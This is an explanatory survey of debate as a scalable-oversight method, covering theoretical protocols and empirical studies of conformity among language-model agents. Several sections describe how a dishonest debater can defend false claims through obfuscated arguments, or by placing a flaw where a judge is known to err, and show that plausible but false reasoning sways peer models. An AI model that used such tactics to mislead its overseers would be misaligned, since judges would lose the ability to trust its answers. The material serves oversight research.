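Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a judge let the two opponents choose what needs checking. Each reply disputes one point in the previous message, until the opponents disagree about a claim small enough for the judge to check.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither discusses the beaches or the weather. The full case for each destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge reads only one path through it. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the winner on this path is the side that the whole tree supports.

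Honest answers will win such debates only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### Ten rounds to reach one step

Suppose a program updates a number 1,024 times by a fixed rule, and Alice gives the wrong final result. The judge has time to check one update. Bob asks Alice for the number after step 512. Since both debaters agree on the starting number, she made a mistake in the first half if her answer is wrong, and in the second half otherwise. Bob picks the half with the mistake, Alice gives the number at its midpoint, and they continue in the same way. The table shows what happens if Alice makes a mistake at step 700 that makes all her later numbers wrong.

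| Round | Alice gives the number after step | Is it right? | Steps still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

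The judge applies the rule once to the number after step 699, gets a different number from Alice's, and rules for Bob. Ten rounds are enough because 1,024/2¹⁰ = 1. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 rounds.

This last check gives the right verdict only if Bob chose the half containing the error in every round. Suppose he had picked steps 769 to 1,024 in round 2. Alice's number after step 768 is wrong, but her later numbers follow from it correctly, so the judge would find a correct step, see no sign of Bob's mistake, and rule for her. If Bob picks the right half 99% of the time, he gets all ten rounds right about 90% of the time. If he picks it 90% of the time, that falls to 35%.

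Bob therefore needs to know the right numbers, which usually means running the whole calculation himself. The method also fails when the steps involve chance. Alice could report that a coin came up heads 1,024 times in a row, and no single toss would look wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to describe how much debate could achieve in principle. They replace the judge with an algorithm *H* that reads the question *q* and the debaters' messages *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁ and outputs 1 if Alice wins. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

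PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of messages *n* such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice has a first message such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next message, and so on until the judge rules for her. Without debaters, the same kind of judge can solve only problems in the class P. One message from a single adviser lets it solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Most researchers think PSPACE is much larger than either class, though nobody has proved it.

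The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power.
- They play optimally, so each finds a winning message whenever one exists.
- The judge applies *H* without error.
- *H* correctly captures what makes an answer right.

Real debates don't meet these conditions. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

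### How few bits the judge has to read

In the 2018 theorem, the judge may read every message. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of the debate the judge could skip. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity (DQC), applies to any function *f* that gives a yes-or-no answer for an *n*-bit input. DQC(*f*) is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict.

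If a circuit of *s* logic gates computes *f*, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of *s* gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Bob names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's two inputs and output, which take three more. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits.

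Their main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can solve efficiently:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

The suffix "/poly" means the judge also gets a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. O(log *n*) means at most a constant multiple of log *n* for large inputs. To keep the reading this short, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's computation of the verdict, gate by gate, and the judge checks only the gate that Bob disputes.

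No protocol can do much better. A judge that reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one after seeing the earlier ones, could look in fewer than 2^*ℓ* places in total. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge therefore needs at least about log₂ *n* queries. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three queries.

For a million-bit input, the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs about 43 queries if the judge's computation takes *n*² gates, and about 63 if it takes *n*³. These numbers are still tiny, but they are higher than the 20 or so queries that the paper concludes are enough however complex the problem, because that figure is the lower bound.

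DQC counts only what the judge reads, not the work the debaters do. In the million-gate example, Alice still writes a million bits, and Bob still has to find the wrong one. The method also requires the debaters to know the judge's circuit, which a human judge can't provide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and judges whose workings are opaque, such as language models, among the open problems.

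### A flaw that neither side can find

Researchers already had reason to worry about debaters with limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

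Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. Fast tests show it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,024 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Because RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, exactly one range does. Bob knows this but can't tell which range it is, so he has to guess each time the debate halves the set of ranges. His chance of reaching the right one after ten halvings is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a range with no factor and rules for Alice.

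Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that his failure to name one proves little. The physics arguments had no comparable weakness. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". One of these must be false, since a true statement can't imply a false one, but each is equally likely to be the false one. She then splits each assertion in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. Bob can honestly say only that any single assertion has a 99.9% chance of being true.

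Honest arguments can look much the same. If each of 1,024 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. The judge would need to be about 99.99% confident in each step to be 90% confident in the whole argument. In the physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99% confident in individual claims before they could side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

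A judge who checks one step at random will always find it correct in a sound argument, and will find it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024 in an argument with one flaw. To have an even chance of catching that flaw, the judge would have to check 512 steps, which defeats the purpose of narrowing. A general rule doesn't help either, because rejecting every long argument in which the opponent alleges an unlocated flaw would exclude many sound ones, and accepting them all would let Alice's trick succeed.

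Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computing power, debate can be trusted only on problems in the class MA, whose answers have a written proof that a polynomial-time judge could check using random choices. That falls well short of the original hope of PSPACE. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe, requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

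### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by giving up the narrowing. Their protocol limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge, hence "doubly efficient". The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both debaters receive instructions for a task. Some steps may call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw.
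2. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step.
3. Bob checks her steps and either accepts them all or names one that is wrong.
4. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

Bob no longer has to guess, because he can test each step in turn against the steps it relies on. For a task with *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most order *T* log *T* computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

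A second version allows for disagreement between people. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate. When a step needs a random outcome, the protocol combines a random number from each debater so that Alice can't choose the outcome herself, such as a thousand coin flips that all land heads.

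The guarantee for this version requires that small shifts in human judgement have only a limited effect on the final answer. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most *δ*, the probability of a final "yes" must change by at most *Kδ*, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task.

A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol needs 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, human judgements to check one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, but the theorem alone does not ensure that the method needs few judgements.

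The protocol also assumes that debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why writing such an argument may be impossible in practice. A model may reach its answer in a short computation that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is far too long to write.

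### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to narrowing but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, breaks the argument into parts, and Bob, now the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more probability he gives to her answer.
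2. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
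5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. The answer depends on all ten, but one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. If he is right, Alice's conclusion is certainly false, even though he hasn't located the flaw. To score, she has to find a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, which he rated 90% likely to be true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

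An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most *ρε* of changing, for some constant *ρ*.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4. A proof with *q* steps that must all hold has *ρ* = *q*, because a single wrong step always breaks the proof and is equally likely to be any of the *q* steps. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits long chains of deduction.

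If the argument has *d* levels and meets both conditions, the honest Alice earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any opponent, on all but a small share of questions. If she is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can hold her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is an error term that he can shrink with more computation. This second guarantee holds even when her argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a true argument that is too delicate, but it does not reward Alice for using a delicate argument to defend a false answer.

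An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 revision lists them as authors and defines stability through the separate probability of each subclaim.

The computation required of Bob grows as 2^(3*q*), or about a billion for ten subclaims. The protocol improves on writing out the whole argument only if *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, so the workable range for the number of subclaims may be narrow. The proof also builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong.

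### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

These guarantees depend on the judge answering the last small question correctly. If people consistently get that question wrong, even a perfectly run debate will end in the wrong verdict.

Narrowing could even make the problem worse. Suppose a judge would overlook a false step at ten of the 1,024 positions in an argument. If Alice's false step falls at random, the judge catches it about 99% of the time. If she knows the ten positions and can put it in one of them, the judge never catches it. Asking the judge again would help with random lapses, but not with a mistake the judge makes every time.

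Irving and colleagues raised this danger in 2018, noting that people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, giving better judges more weight, and training people to judge. The later debates about little-known technologies support their worry, since most people who began with a false general belief still chose the wrong claim afterwards.

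The 2023 protocol tolerates small biases. If *K* is 2 and people's answers are off by at most five percentage points on every question, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most ten points. But if nearly everyone is wrong about some question, the bias on it is close to 100 points, and the condition no longer usefully limits the change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could work when human judgement is completely wrong on a limited set of questions.

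Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) offer a partial answer in *How to Avoid Debate*, with protocols in which a single model proves to the judge that it carried out a task correctly. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. One group of their protocols applies to robust tasks, whose result stays the same if a small fraction *ε* of the human answers change. Because a few false answers can't alter the result, the judge can check only a sample of the answers. In the most efficient version, the sample size is proportional to 1/*ε*, but the guarantee holds only against a model with limited computing power.

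Robustness also protects the result from human error, as long as people answer no more than that fraction of the questions wrongly. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though a vote can't correct a bias the voters share. Some tasks can't be robust because their result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no single-model protocol can verify such tasks efficiently.

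Irving has pointed out in an online discussion that a systematic bias may lead to a wrong answer whichever debate protocol is used. Debate is meant to be a quick way to reach the conclusion that people would reach by working through the whole argument themselves. If their biases would make that conclusion wrong, reaching it faster does not help. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether the estimator in a prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit such biases. The estimator would need a way to recognise which questions people get wrong without relying on their answers.

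## What changes an agent's answer when the debaters decide among themselves?

In peer deliberation, each agent reads the others' messages and then decides on an answer, much as a separate judge would. But it has usually given an answer already, and that answer is in the same prompt as the arguments against it. The others read its new answer in the next round, so a mistake that one agent accepts can spread to the whole group.

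In an October 2026 study, Batra and colleagues tested this on 2,400 questions. A third are about knowledge and reasoning, a third about values and moral judgment, and a third about safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of the 2,400, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have none, so a changed answer there shows that the agent was influenced but not whether its answer improved.

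The researchers used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each group had three copies of one model and deliberated for three rounds, or twelve on a subset of 600 questions. The researchers compared every group with a reflection control, in which the copies saw no peer messages.

This control can filter out many changes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On the 1,040 questions where the paper analysed a disagreement, the copies changed 37% of their answers when merely asked to reconsider. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29% to a peer's answer when shown their peers' choices without the reasons.

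How often a model changes its answer on its own also depends on the model and the prompt. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A reflection control is therefore fair only if its prompt uses the same wording as the deliberation prompt.

### New answers that come before the reasoning

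Batra and colleagues forced Qwen to answer before it wrote any reasoning. When Qwen went on to change its answer, this early answer often already matched the new one. The table also shows the other two models and the reflection control, again counting only changed answers.

| Model | After reading peers | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
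| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes after reading peers, the agent did not need its written reasoning to reach the new answer. Without peers, an agent that changed its answer usually reached the new one only as it wrote. The transcript looks the same in both cases, with an argument followed by a new answer.

Batra and colleagues also inserted text before Qwen's forced answer. Repeated filler left the gap between deliberation and reflection at about 47 points, but reasoning that Qwen had written for another question cut it from 43 points to under 5. They conclude that arbitrary text in the form of reasoning does not preserve the effect. However, the figure for deliberation fell only to 52.6%, while the one for reflection rose to 48.0%. Most of the narrowing came from agents without peers giving their eventual new answer earlier, so the test doesn't show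 that irrelevant reasoning cancels the influence of peers. Perhaps any text that looks like reasoning makes the model more likely to abandon its previous answer.

### A peer's answer and its reasons

A peer's message contains an answer and an argument for it. Batra and colleagues showed agents each part separately and measured the log-odds shift from the agent's own answer towards the peer's, compared with a prompt that contained no peer messages. These are the results for Qwen:

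| What the agent sees of its peers' messages | Log-odds shift | Odds of the peer's answer multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning without the final-answer line | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Whole messages | 1.95 | 7.0 |

The share of the influence that comes from the reasoning is

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69%.

The share was similar for knowledge (66%), safety (72%) and values (70%) questions. Gemma's share was 60% across all questions. On values questions alone, Llama's was 66% and Gemma's was 68%.

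For Qwen, the separate effects of the answer and the reasons add up almost exactly to the effect of the whole message, so dividing the influence between them makes sense. The whole message's effect was 0.69 larger than the sum for Llama and 0.43 smaller for Gemma, so in those two models the effect of an answer depends on whether reasons come with it.

The 69% probably overstates how much the reasons contribute on their own, because the researchers removed only the line with the final answer, and an argument usually makes its conclusion obvious. An agent that read "the reaction releases heat, which rules out A and C" would learn a lot about the peer's answer, even if it ignored the chemistry.

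An influential argument can also be false. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed an agent one peer supporting a wrong answer and varied only the text around that answer. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
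| With generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but false reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

False reasoning about the actual question was the most persuasive on all three models. Generic text made the wrong answer more persuasive to GPT-4o but less persuasive to DeepSeek, so adding words does not always help. The messages with reasoning were also the longest by about 100 tokens, which may explain some of their effect.

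These rates would be much too high as estimates for ordinary deliberation, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving up right answers after reading its peers' responses. That selection also makes it unfair to compare GPT-4o's overall rate with those of the other two models.

### Who seems to have written the message

Agents give more weight to text that the prompt attributes to them. When Batra and colleagues swapped only the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's, the log-odds shifted towards the text now labelled as the agent's own. The shift was 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Placing the "own" response before or after the peers' responses changed the log-odds by at most 0.03.

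All three agents are copies of one model, so an agent has no good reason to favor its own text over a peer's. This preference can still protect a right answer from a bad argument, but it protects wrong answers just as well.

The researchers also varied whether the prompt described a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and whether the peer's track record "on questions like this" was strong, poor or unknown. The table gives the log-odds shift towards the peer's answer.

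| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Strong instead of poor track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than status for every model, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Status had much influence only on Gemma. Favoring track record is sensible, because a record on similar questions is better evidence than a job title.

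The researchers checked whether this ordering also held inside the models by copying the internal activity from a run with one description into a run with another. They scaled the changes for record and status to the same size. The record still had about four times as much effect as status on Qwen, 14 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma.

The track records were invented, however, and the agents could not check them, so a false claim to a good record would presumably work as well as a true one. If a system gives agents descriptions of their peers, it should take the track records from actual results and not let agents write their own.

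### Blocking the route from message to answer

Batra and colleagues also looked inside the model to trace how a peer's message affects its answer. In most language models, information can pass from one token to a later one only through attention. Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity gives it a weight of e^(−∞) = 0, so later tokens receive no information from it.

The researchers did this for all the tokens in the disagreeing peers' messages, at every attention layer. They blocked access for every later token, because a token between the message and the answer could otherwise read the message and pass its content on. They then calculated the share of influence removed:

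(normal margin − margin with blocking) / (normal margin − margin with filler instead of the messages).

The margin is the log-odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. Suppose it is normally 2.0, but falls to 0 when filler replaces the messages and to 0.4 with blocking. The messages then add 2.0 to the margin, and blocking removes 1.6 of that, or 80% of their influence.

Blocking removed 80% of the influence on Qwen, 132% on Llama and 117% on Gemma. Figures above 100% mean that blocking changed the margin more than replacing the messages did. Batra and colleagues interpret them as meaning that blocking removed all of the influence.

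Qwen's result is lower because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 are recurrent layers, which process tokens in order and update a running summary with each one. By the time the agent answers, the peers' messages have already changed this summary. The recurrent layers have no attention scores to block, so some of the peers' influence remains.

This result does not show that the recurrent layers normally carry 20% of the influence, because the two routes may carry much of the same information when both are open, and the researchers had no comparable way to block the recurrent route alone. The three models also differ in other ways, although a separate test likewise found that information about the peer's track record stayed at its original tokens through more of Qwen's layers than Llama's.

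When the researchers blocked only the answer token from attending to the messages, the messages lost just 20 to 30% of their influence. Most of the influence passed through tokens between the messages and the answer. Someone who checked only which messages the answer token attends to would therefore miss most of a peer's influence, even in a model without recurrent layers.

### More agreement, little more accuracy

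Deliberation made the groups only slightly more accurate than a majority vote on their first answers, but it made them noticeably more likely to agree on a wrong answer than reflection did. Both rows show the difference in percentage points.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, deliberation minus initial vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, deliberation minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

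Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Its groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 19.2% of questions after deliberation, compared with 11.8% after reflection. These figures exclude questions with numeric answers or with responses the software couldn't read. If Batra and colleagues had included the unreadable responses, the gain over the vote would have looked like about three points, because those responses were most common among the first answers and counted as mistakes in the vote.

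Groups usually settled on the answer most of their members started with. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, 73 to 83% adopted the initial majority's answer. When that majority was wrong, deliberation ended in unanimous agreement on its answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In their ordinary groups, about half of the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it under reflection had no correct peer.

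The ordinary groups were right 77.35% of the time after either deliberation or reflection, up from 76.2% in the initial vote, so reconsidering alone accounted for the whole gain. Compared with reflection, deliberation changed the group's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for such results. In its experiments across seven benchmarks, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of deliberation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Batra and colleagues later adopted the paper's protocol.

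In their model, an agent keeps a count for each answer and chooses each one in proportion to its count. Reading a peer's answer adds 1 to that answer's count. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. Its peer is a copy, so the peer is also right 60% of the time. After reading one answer from the peer, the agent's average chance of being right is

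0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

A peer may move an agent toward or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero, which makes the process a martingale. A vote can still raise the group's accuracy, because most agents are likely to be right even if each favors the right answer only slightly.

The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons, but real agents respond to reasons, which could make deliberation better or worse than the model predicts. On the disputed questions in Hao's experiment, agents were right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after reading their peers' full reasoning. The reasoning helped individual agents slightly but did not help the group's vote.

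Making agents more stubborn does not clearly help. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. These agents switched from right answers to wrong ones less often, by 1.4 percentage points, but they also accepted corrections less often, by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not measurably improve.

### What three matching answers are worth

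Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents could have made different mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If two of them always copy the third, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

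Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters. Let *ρ* be the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, and let *σ*² be the variance of a single agent's result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average of three agents' results then has variance

*σ*²(1 + 2*ρ*)/3.

For *n* independent agents, it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

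*n* = 3/(1 + 2*ρ*).

With no correlation, three agents count as three voters. With *ρ* = 0.9, they count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07.

After three rounds of deliberation, groups of three agents had 1.07 effective voters on the questions with reference answers, for all three models. Under reflection, they had 1.27 to 1.62. Even agents that never communicate have well under three effective voters, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions easy or hard.

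Batra and colleagues therefore also looked at only the questions on which the first answers differed. After twelve rounds, deliberating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters on these questions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Of the groups that had started out divided, 94 to 99% were now unanimous after deliberating and about 36% after reflection.

A group with about one effective voter could still be right most of the time if its members all moved to the best-supported answer. But someone who sees three matching answers after a long discussion should give them little more weight than a single answer.

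### Opinions that hardly move

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found much less movement in discussions of 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Each group had two or three agents. Some groups used copies of one GPT-5.6 model, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined GPT-5.6 Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. On each turn, an agent replied to one message, said how much it agreed with it, and gave its current answer. Qian also assigned each turn a friendly, neutral or hostile tone.

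Tone had a large effect on stated agreement. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with the other side's message in 71 to 96% of friendly replies but only 10 to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' agreement labels chose the same label 82 to 92% of the time, so the difference also appeared in the text.

The agents' answers to the survey questions hardly changed. In the two-member groups, agents switched options on 4 to 5% of turns. Across all groups, 92.2 to 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones.

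In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling gave up that claim but kept its answer. An outside reader could easily mistake such an exchange for a dispute about the question itself.

Qian also forced disagreement by secretly telling one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent then leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, compared with 26% in the original discussions. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% originally. Qwen did become less sure of its reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated its own earlier statement 5.54 after forced opposition, compared with 6.76 when filler replaced the peer's message.

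The agents rarely changed their conclusions partly because they had little to disagree about. Even on turns with a neutral tone, they strongly agreed with 65 to 92% of the messages they received. Based on the counts in Qian's results, agents in two-member groups changed their main conclusion in roughly 11 to 22% of the turns that followed a peer's disagreement, which is still low but several times the overall rate.

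In nearly all of these changes, the agent said it agreed with the peer's objection. For example, one survey question asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that a sexual orientation does not in itself harm or coerce anyone. Inkling replied that people who ask this question usually mean gay people and their relationships, so the answer could sound evasive. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable".

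Qian suggests that Inkling succeeded because it raised a point missing from Terra's reasoning, and that this is rare when all agents have the same prompt and similar knowledge. If so, giving agents different information or tools would do more to change their answers than telling them to disagree. This would fit the results from debates with a hidden source, but Qian did not test it.

### Moral dilemmas, where the model matters most

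In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 1,000 everyday dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dilemmas came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, and the researchers picked the ones that commenters disagreed on most. The models could choose from five verdicts, including that nobody was at fault.

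In the simultaneous version, two models gave verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds in total. The published revision rates cover all 1,000 dilemmas, including the many on which the models agreed in the first round. The last column estimates the rate for only the dilemmas on which they initially disagreed.

| Model and opponent | Changed its verdict, all dilemmas | Changed its verdict, initial disagreements |
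| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 against Gemini | 0.6% | about 1% |
| GPT-4.1 against Claude | 3.1% | about 9% |
| Claude against GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | about 83% |
| Claude against Gemini | 34.1% | about 70% |
| Gemini against Claude | 33.3% | about 70% |
| Gemini against GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | about 89% |

After an initial disagreement, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, while the other two models usually did. But when the models spoke in turn and Claude gave its verdict first, GPT-4.1 agreed at once in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed at once in only about 40%. The two had agreed on 66% when answering independently, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict apparently made Claude less likely to give the same one.

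Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate an agent's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow other agents. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were 8.3 times higher if it had chosen that verdict in the previous round, and 9.2 times higher for each model that had already given that verdict in the current round. The corresponding multipliers were 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude, and 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 tended to follow the other models if it had not yet answered, and to repeat its own verdict once it had.

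Qian found a similar pattern in Qwen3.8-27B. The probability the model gave to its chosen option rose from 46% before it had stated any answer to 93% once its own answer was in the prompt. Qian attributes this rise to stating an answer, not to the discussion.

A model that often changes its verdict is not necessarily easy to persuade. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model in the study, in up to 45% of dilemmas, but its discussions also failed to reach agreement about twice as often as those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It often switched without ending up at the other side's verdict. The study had no control in which models reflected alone, so it can't show how many of these changes would have happened without a peer. The researchers also ran each discussion only once, with models that are now old.

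### Does the type of question explain the difference?

Qian's agents kept their opinions, while many of the agents that Batra and colleagues tested moved towards their peers. The detailed results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that discussion can change opinions as well as answers about facts. Compared with reflection, deliberation raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, but only 20 on hard academic questions. It made almost no difference on clear moral norms and openly harmful requests, where the agents already agreed.

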